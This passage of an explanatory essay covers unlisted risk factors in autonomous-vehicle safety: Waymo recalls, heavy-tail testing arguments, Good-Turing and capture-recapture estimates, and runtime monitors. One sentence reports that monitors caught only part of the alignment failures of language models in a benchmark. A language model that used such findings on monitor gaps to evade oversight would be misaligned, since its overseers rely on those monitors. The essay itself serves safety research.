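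The taxis still failed after the update, even though the factor was listed and the engineers had worked on it specifically. This doesn't show that they got worse, because the period after the update was several times longer than the period before it, and the fleet had grown. Koopman cites a news report about a school district that tried to help Waymo train its cars for school buses, also without success.

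In April 2026, six Waymo taxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven of its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June and returned to the freeways.

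Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. California banned the taxis from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways nationwide. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reports that Waymo issued a second recall at the same time, over how its taxis respond to people directing traffic.

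Construction zones were on Waymo's list by May at the latest. The April failures could have come from a lack of examples, since the cars didn't recognise the signs. That explanation is less convincing for the autumn incidents, which followed two rounds of improvements. But nobody outside the company can tell whether those incidents involved the same kinds of closure as before, or layouts that were still missing from the data.

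Koopman would count all of these as gaps in the data. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything under-represented in training, and argues that any mistake without an equipment fault is an edge case by definition. On this view, a system can never fail in a condition that the training data covers well. The definition also obscures whether more data would have prevented a mistake. More pictures of school buses would not obviously have helped a taxi that had already stopped for the bus and then wrongly calculated that it was in the way.

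The condition was missing from the design in only one of these three cases, but this doesn't show that unlisted factors are a minor problem, because incidents are a biased sample. Investigators can only report a cause they can name, so a factor that nobody can name will be recorded as "unexplained" or under a familiar heading. Recalls also tend to follow repeated failures, while an unlisted condition may be so rare that it causes only one accident.

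### Many rare surprises

Koopman's best-known argument is about how many such conditions there may be. *Software Risk and Autonomy* compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and the developers test for a billion miles and fix every problem they find.

Suppose a car encounters a surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles, the developers see each kind about ten times and may be able to fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles, they see only about 1% of them. Fixing those reduces the rate only slightly, from one surprise every million miles to one every 1.01 million.

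The developers see about 1,000 surprises in either world, but the same ones keep coming back in the first, while nearly every one is new in the second. Statisticians can use such repeats to estimate how much remains unseen.

Real roads probably have a mixture of common and rare surprises. If surprise i occurs at a rate of λᵢ per mile, and the developers fix it permanently the first time they see it, the expected rate of surprises after M test miles is

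R(M) = Σ λᵢ · exp(−λᵢM)

because exp(−λᵢM) is the probability that surprise i has not yet occurred. Suppose there are 10 fairly rare hazards, 1,000 rarer ones and 100,000 extremely rare ones, and each group initially causes one surprise per million miles:

| Test miles | From the 10 | From the 1,000 | From the 100,000 | Total per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
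| 1 billion | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| 10 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 billion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The first billion miles of testing remove more than half the danger, but the next nine billion remove much less because almost all the remaining danger comes from hazards that testers rarely encounter. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very rare events have too much combined probability to ignore. Even Tesla's 9 billion miles of supervised driving would reveal only about 9% of the hazards in the rarest group.

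The argument shows what would follow if surprises had a heavy tail, but the numbers are invented, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. The calculation assumes that one sighting leads to a permanent repair, which is too optimistic, as the school buses show. It also treats every kind of surprise as separate, which is too pessimistic because a repair for one may also help with similar ones. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) accepts that developers can generalise from what they have seen to whole classes of unusual situations, but warns that a heavy tail could still defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. A car may also handle a rare condition correctly the first time it meets it.

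The industry's experience so far is consistent with the argument but does not prove it. Koopman writes in the 2026 essay that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many edge cases to catch them all.

### What can a team claim instead?

A team can claim that its list is complete relative to a stated model of the world. The CV-HAZOP experts could show that they had considered all 884 combinations of their parameters and guide words. Burton expresses the general form of such a claim as a contract:

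for every input i, A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about where and how the system operates, M(i) is the system's output for input i, and G is what the developers guarantee about that output. This formulation lets a critic challenge a specific claim. For example, anyone in Tempe could have shown that the assumption "Pedestrians cross only at crosswalks" was false.

Under this claim, the model may still leave something out. For example, when the CV-HAZOP researchers turned to LiDAR, they had to extend a model that had been complete by its own criteria. Burton accepts that developers need a separate argument that their assumptions are true and stay true during operation. Developers also can't check the contract for every input, so they have to infer from a sample that it holds.

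A team can also restrict the ODD. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit, but it only slowed down and drove into the water. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

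Broad restrictions protect against unlisted factors better than narrow ones do. A ban on freeways removes every danger specific to freeways, including those nobody has thought of, while a rule against flooded roads removes only a condition somebody has already identified. But the freeway ban also removes a useful part of the service, and unlisted factors can still cause failures on the remaining roads. Uber had limited its test cars to 45 miles per hour and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The Tempe crash happened within all of those limits, on a dry, lit city street.

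Restrictions also have to be enforced. Uber's software kept the cars on their mapped routes but relied on the operators to avoid bad weather. A system can use cameras to check the weather itself, but a check that relies on machine learning will also make mistakes.

Finally, a team can give up on completeness and try to show that the remaining risk is small enough. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise industry standards for terminology that emphasises specifically identified hazards. ISO 21448 goes somewhat further by requiring developers to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. In Burton's version of this requirement, the probability of a sufficiently correct output, among inputs that satisfy the assumptions, must reach a set minimum.

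Road tests can support a claim about the accident rate without naming any risk factors, because the cars encounter unlisted conditions as well as listed ones. If a fleet drives 300 million miles without a critical accident, its developers can be 95% confident that the rate of such accidents is below one per 100 million miles. Some of the remaining accidents will still come from causes nobody predicted. The result holds only if future driving resembles the test driving and the software stays the same.

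The last condition is very hard to meet. Waymo released the software behind the school bus failures on 20 August 2025 and began replacing it 11 weeks later. For the 3,067 vehicles to complete 300 million miles in that time, each would have had to average 53 miles per hour, day and night. In practice, developers have to carry over evidence from earlier versions and argue that an update has introduced no new risk factor, which would have been wrong for the August release.

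A low average may also fail to satisfy regulators once they know about a particular danger. Rivers reports that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that nobody was hurt in the autumn freeway incidents. California's motor vehicle department still called the taxis' freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because the taxis kept entering construction zones where people were working.

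## What can be done about risk factors nobody listed?

Nobody can show that a list of risk factors is complete, but a team can estimate how often new ones will turn up from how often past surprises have repeated. If nearly every surprise so far has been the only one of its kind, as in Koopman's hypothetical world with 100,000 kinds of surprise, the team should expect the next one to be a new kind too.

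### The Good-Turing estimate

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this idea while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). They estimated the missing mass, the probability that the next observation belongs to a category not yet seen, as

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once.

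To see why this works, suppose a team picks one of its n drives at random and pretends it hasn't happened yet. The drive would add a new combination of conditions only if no other drive had the same one. That is true of f₁ of the n drives, so the probability is f₁/n. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, explain that the estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a sample one drive smaller. For the full sample, its average error is at most 2/(n + 1), or 0.02 percentage points for 10,000 drives.

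Suppose a team records one combination of conditions for each of 10,000 drives, and 120 combinations appear only once. The missing mass is 120/10,000, or 1.2%. The team then adds road surface to its description, which splits many of the combinations and raises the number seen once to 900. The missing mass is now 9%, although the drives are the same. Both figures can be correct because they are the probabilities of different events. A team that recorded only whether it was day or night would get 0%. A low missing mass is therefore not evidence that the list of factors is complete.

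The team also has to decide what counts as one observation. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, gives the example of a butterfly collector who tends to catch members of the same species together. Treating days as independent is therefore more plausible than treating single butterflies as independent. For a car, a drive is the equivalent of a day. If the team counted video frames instead, a combination that occurred on one drive for two seconds would appear in 60 frames. Hardly any combination would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be close to zero.

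Even with drives as the unit, the formula assumes that future drives resemble past ones. Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, call examples "benign" if they are missing by chance and "malignant" if they are missing because the sampling was biased. More data collected the same way will supply the benign examples but not the malignant ones. A fleet that drives only in summer could reduce its missing mass to nearly zero without recording any snow.

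Small samples make the estimate unstable. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a language model answers the same question 15 times and gives six different answers, three of which appear only once. The estimate is therefore 3/15, or 20%, close to the true value of 21%. It would have been 27% if four answers had appeared only once, and 13% if two had.

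For planning, it can be more useful to know how many new combinations further driving will bring. If the extra driving is t times the driving so far, the Good-Toulmin estimate is

t·f₁ − t²·f₂ + t³·f₃ − …

where f₂ is the number of combinations seen twice, and so on. Suppose 120 combinations appeared once, 50 twice, 25 three times and 10 four times. Another 5,000 drives, half as many as before, should bring about 60 − 12.5 + 3.1 − 0.6 = 50 new ones. Eriksson finds the formula close to the best possible as long as the new collection is no larger than the old one. Beyond that, the powers of t grow and the estimate soon becomes useless.

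### Blind-spot mass

A combination with one or two examples is hardly better covered than one with none. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the missing mass to combinations with few examples, which they call under-supported states. Their measure is

B(τ) = Σ P(x), summed over all states x with fewer than τ examples

where P(x) is the probability of the state in use. B(1) is the missing mass.

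They calculated the blind-spot mass for motion data from wrist sensors, which a model uses to recognise activities such as walking or falling, and for 275 hospital admissions grouped by main diagnosis. B(5) was 94.9% in both cases. They also described a public activity dataset, with 1,533 five-second recordings of two people, in increasing detail. This gave 14 states for activity alone, 44 with the tilt of the sensor added, and 78 with the intensity of the movement added as well. The blind-spot mass rose with each addition.

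The wrist-sensor and hospital results may match simply because the samples are small and the categories fine. Pal and colleagues instead take the match as evidence that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning. If a hospital had 200 equally common diagnoses, and so no rare ones, their calculation would still give about 95% for 275 admissions. The wrist-sensor dataset has 1,674 recordings, and a B(5) of 94.9% would require the description to divide them into nearly 400 states. With the 78 states of the public dataset, B(5) could not exceed about 20%, because states with at most four examples each could hold only 312 of the 1,533 recordings.

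The paper presents the measure as a Good-Turing method, but the calculation uses each state's observed frequency in place of P(x). This gives any state that never appeared a probability of zero, so B(1) is always zero, however much the data is missing. The effect on B(5) is small. A Good-Turing version would count the recordings in states with up to five examples instead of up to four, which could raise the 94.9% but not lower it.

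The paper also derives a "coverage-imposed accuracy ceiling":

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported states + B × accuracy on the rest

This is the law of total probability, which holds however the inputs are divided in two. It limits accuracy only if the model does badly on states with few examples, and someone has to measure whether it does. If B is 95% and the model is right 95% of the time on supported states and 90% on the rest, overall accuracy is 90.25%.

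The breakdown of B by state is more useful to a data collector than the total. Pal and colleagues also weight each state by the harm an error would do. In their illustration, falls get more weight than climbing stairs, so recordings of falls become a higher priority to collect.

### Comparing two experts' lists

Before a team has data from a system's use, it can use capture-recapture to estimate how many risk factors are missing from its experts' lists. Biologists use this method to count animals. They tag the animals in one catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch is tagged.

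Suppose one analyst lists 60 risk factors and another lists 50, with 30 in common. The second analyst found 30 of the first one's 60 factors, or half. If that analyst also found half of all the factors that exist, the total is

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 factors, so about 20 are missing.

The calculation assumes that one analyst finding a factor doesn't change how likely the other is to find it. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives everyday examples where this fails: people who seek medical care may be more likely to seek social services and less likely to be arrested. The assumption fails for risk factors because some are more obvious than others. Suppose there are 40 obvious factors, which each analyst finds 90% of the time, and 60 obscure ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each analyst lists 48 factors,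 and about 35 appear on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 66, which implies that both analysts missed only about five factors, when they actually missed about 39. A factor that neither analyst could think of has no effect on the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high if the analysts' lists overlap little because one concentrates on weather and the other on traffic. An overestimate is less worrying than a shared blind spot, since it makes the team search for longer.

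Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, used the method on a real safety analysis. Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked two contractors to compete for a contract for equipment carried on a land vehicle, and each kept its own list of hazards. Independent safety auditors matched the lists halfway through the assessment and again at the end:

| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Found in total | Estimated total |
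|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

By the end, the estimate was that the contractors had missed about one hazard between them. That is probably too low, because both teams used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, and worked to the same safety standard, so they are likely to have missed some of the same hazards. Different auditors made the two comparisons, and matching hazards across the lists takes judgement. For example, one contractor listed "human error" where the other listed stress, poor training and poor manuals.

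In the comparison, the teams agreed on the severity of 23 of the 35 shared hazards, but two of the others were rated "negligible" by one team and "catastrophic" by the other. Differences between the designs explained most of the large gaps.

There is little evidence that such estimates are accurate. Software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an early study of 13 design reviews in which nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, noted that few studies had compared predictions with the number of defects that remained. A high estimate is therefore a reason to keep looking for risk factors, but a team should not stop just because the estimate is low. The team can reduce the number of factors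 that all its lists miss by comparing lists made in different ways, such as an expert checklist and the results of an error search.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor looks for problems while the system is operating. The simplest kind checks whether each input falls within the ODD. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a model that inspects welds in photographs. Experts set limits on brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the part may be off-centre (5 millimetres), and software can reject any image outside them. This check covers only factors already listed. To catch others, a monitor has to detect inputs unlike the training data, or signs that the model is behaving oddly.

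*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* compares all three on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle. The unusual-input monitor measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges, and rejects extreme values. The third monitor compares the model's final internal values with those from correct detections in training. On 2,212 synthetic test images, the model made errors on 20.2%. The last two columns follow from the published results:

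| Monitor | Correct images rejected, as a share of all images | All images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 15.9% | 20.5% | 23% |
| Unusual input | 15.0% | 19.1% | 20% |
| Model behaviour | 6.6% | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 31.1% | 40.8% | 48% |

Rejecting a given share of images at random would catch about the same share of errors. The ODD and unusual-input monitors did hardly better than that, and only the model-behaviour monitor was clearly useful. Together, the three rejected 41% of the images to catch 48% of the errors. The paper concludes that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

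The unusual-input monitor reacted much more strongly to artificial fog, but that didn't make it good at finding errors. In the densest fog, the model was still right on 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected 95% of them. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the model failed on 39% of the images, and the monitor caught only 16% of those failures.

Natural changes are a harder test than artificial fog, because they are often subtle. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. Some of the skin photographs had ink marks, which were absent from the lesion classifier's training images. A widely used method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, had an AUC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black. The lesions are reddish,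 so the method was better at detecting marks that resembled them. Most of the other methods also got worse when the mark's colour differed from the lesion's. Recolouring the colour charts in other photographs ruled out the choice of images as the cause.

A change that is easy to detect is not necessarily harmful. *CURE-OOD* (2026) studied how differences in the way hospitals acquire medical scans affect predictions of patient survival. Across 16 combinations of task and change, it found a correlation of only 0.26 (rank correlation 0.05) between the loss of accuracy and how well its best-performing type of monitor detected the change.

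The detector that did best elsewhere may not do best on a team's own data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that the best detector changed in 7 of 13 settings. In *SABRE* (2026), some methods that were among the best on ordinary photographs did worse than chance on images of human tissue, where they rated normal tissue as more unusual than real outliers.

Monitoring a stream of inputs works better than checking each one alone, but takes longer. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that checks on single satellite images took milliseconds or less but were only modestly accurate, while checks on groups of images worked better once enough images had arrived. For software that predicts the paths of other road users, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes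 this as a trade-off between false alarms and delay. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 13 metres for every second of delay.

Designers of text monitors face similar choices. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) detected 86.8% of the changes it introduced into the inputs of safety classifiers, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10%. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors on unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour by language models. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor model caught 38.8% of the failures, and adding two checks for unusual text raised this to 44.8%.

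When the real event is rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an unlisted condition occurs on one drive in 1,000, and a monitor detects it 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary drives. In 1,000 drives it will raise about 51 alarms, of which about one is real. Passengers will not put up with this for long if every alarm stops the car, but if an alarm only saves the recording for later review, reviewing 51 recordings is manageable.

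### Factors that monitors cannot detect

A monitor that looks for unusual inputs can't detect a risk factor that is common in the training data. Collapsed lungs without a chest drain made up a fifth of the positive cases in the X-ray dataset, so they were not unusual. Such a monitor also can't detect a condition, such as a stopped school bus, that becomes dangerous only because of a software update.

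A detector of unfamiliar inputs that relies on the model's own features also cannot detect differences that the model has learned to ignore. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives the example of a model trained only to tell cars from trucks. If a dog happens to match the features that distinguish trucks, the model may confidently label it a truck, and neither the model's features nor its confidence will reveal the mistake. The paper argues that this is a basic flaw in using such models to find unfamiliar inputs, which a better score cannot fix.

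Checks on simple properties of the image avoid this weakness but miss unusual combinations. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothing in front of a dark car may barely change the image's brightness, colour or number of edges. No check on the image can detect a factor that makes errors more harmful but doesn't appear in the image, such as worn brakes.

### Adding failures from operation to the list

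Risk factors that monitors miss may still show up in accidents. The safety researcher Suokas used accident reports to score several methods of hazard analysis, in studies that Caseley and colleagues summarise. Teams first used a method to list a system's hazards, and the researchers then compared the list with accident and incident reports. HAZOP had found 71% of the hazards in the reports, a share that Suokas called the method's validity.

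*Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* (Park, Pasman and Rogers, 2018) reports that studies made after incidents commonly find that analysts had identified only half of the important scenarios. This is lower than the 85% to 88% that capture-recapture gave for each defence contractor, although the figures concern different systems. Accident reports probably make lists look worse than they are, because engineers had a chance to prevent the hazards that analysts foresaw.

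Caseley and colleagues found no published evidence that industry had gone on to use Suokas's measures. A developer with a fleet could apply the same idea continuously:

1. **Describe.** Investigators write down the conditions of each failure in their own words before looking at the list, so that they don't force a new condition into an old category.
2. **Match.** They check whether the list contains each condition, and whether the training and test data contain examples of it.
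3. **Search.** If a condition is new, they add it and look for it in old recordings, which may contain examples that nobody labelled.
4. **Measure.** They test the model on those examples, since the condition may have been present without causing the failure.
5. **Count.** They record how many kinds of failure have occurred only once.

The last step returns to the Good-Turing estimate and applies it to kinds of failure, which can include unlisted factors because investigators can name a new kind of failure after it happens. Suppose a fleet has 40 failures in 10,000 drives, no more than one per drive, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind. The chance that the next drive has a new kind of failure is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 12/40, or 30%, so the list still has large gaps. However, investigators have to name failures consistently.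 If one writes "wet road" and another writes "standing water" for the same cause, they record a repeated kind of failure as two one-off kinds.

### When are new factors rare enough?

The missing mass alone is a poor guide to when a team can stop looking. A missing mass of 1% could be a single condition that occurs on one drive in 100, or 1,000 conditions that each occur on one drive in 100,000. The single condition would be well worth finding. A team could also stop too early by luck, as *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns, because estimates of the missing mass vary so much in small samples.

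Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, propose a different rule: stop when the most common category not yet seen is almost certainly rarer than a chosen limit. For one category named in advance, the calculation is the "rule of three". If it never occurs in n independent drives, the team can be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than about 3/n of drives. For M possible categories at once, a simple version of the bound is

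ln(M / 0.05) / n

Suppose a team wants to be 95% confident that every unseen cell of the stop-sign table occurs on fewer than one drive in 1,000. With M = 1,728, the team needs ln(1,728 / 0.05) / 0.001, or about 10,450 drives.

When some factors are unlisted, nobody knows M, the number of possible kinds of failure. Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful bound can be fixed in advance without some limit on the number of categories, and they develop bounds that adapt to the data. A team can also set M very high, because the bound depends only on its logarithm. Allowing for a million kinds of failure instead of 1,728 raises the number of drives needed from 10,450 to about 16,800. The guarantee covers only kinds of failure that investigators would recognise and record, on drives like those in the sample.

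The limit has to depend on how much harm the failure does. A failure that makes the car stop unnecessarily may be acceptable in one drive in 1,000, but one that kills somebody is not. With a limit of one drive in 100 million, the same calculation requires about 1.7 billion drives. The team also has to restart its count of failures after a major software update. Its records of which conditions the cars have encountered remain valid and can help the team choose what to test first in the new version.
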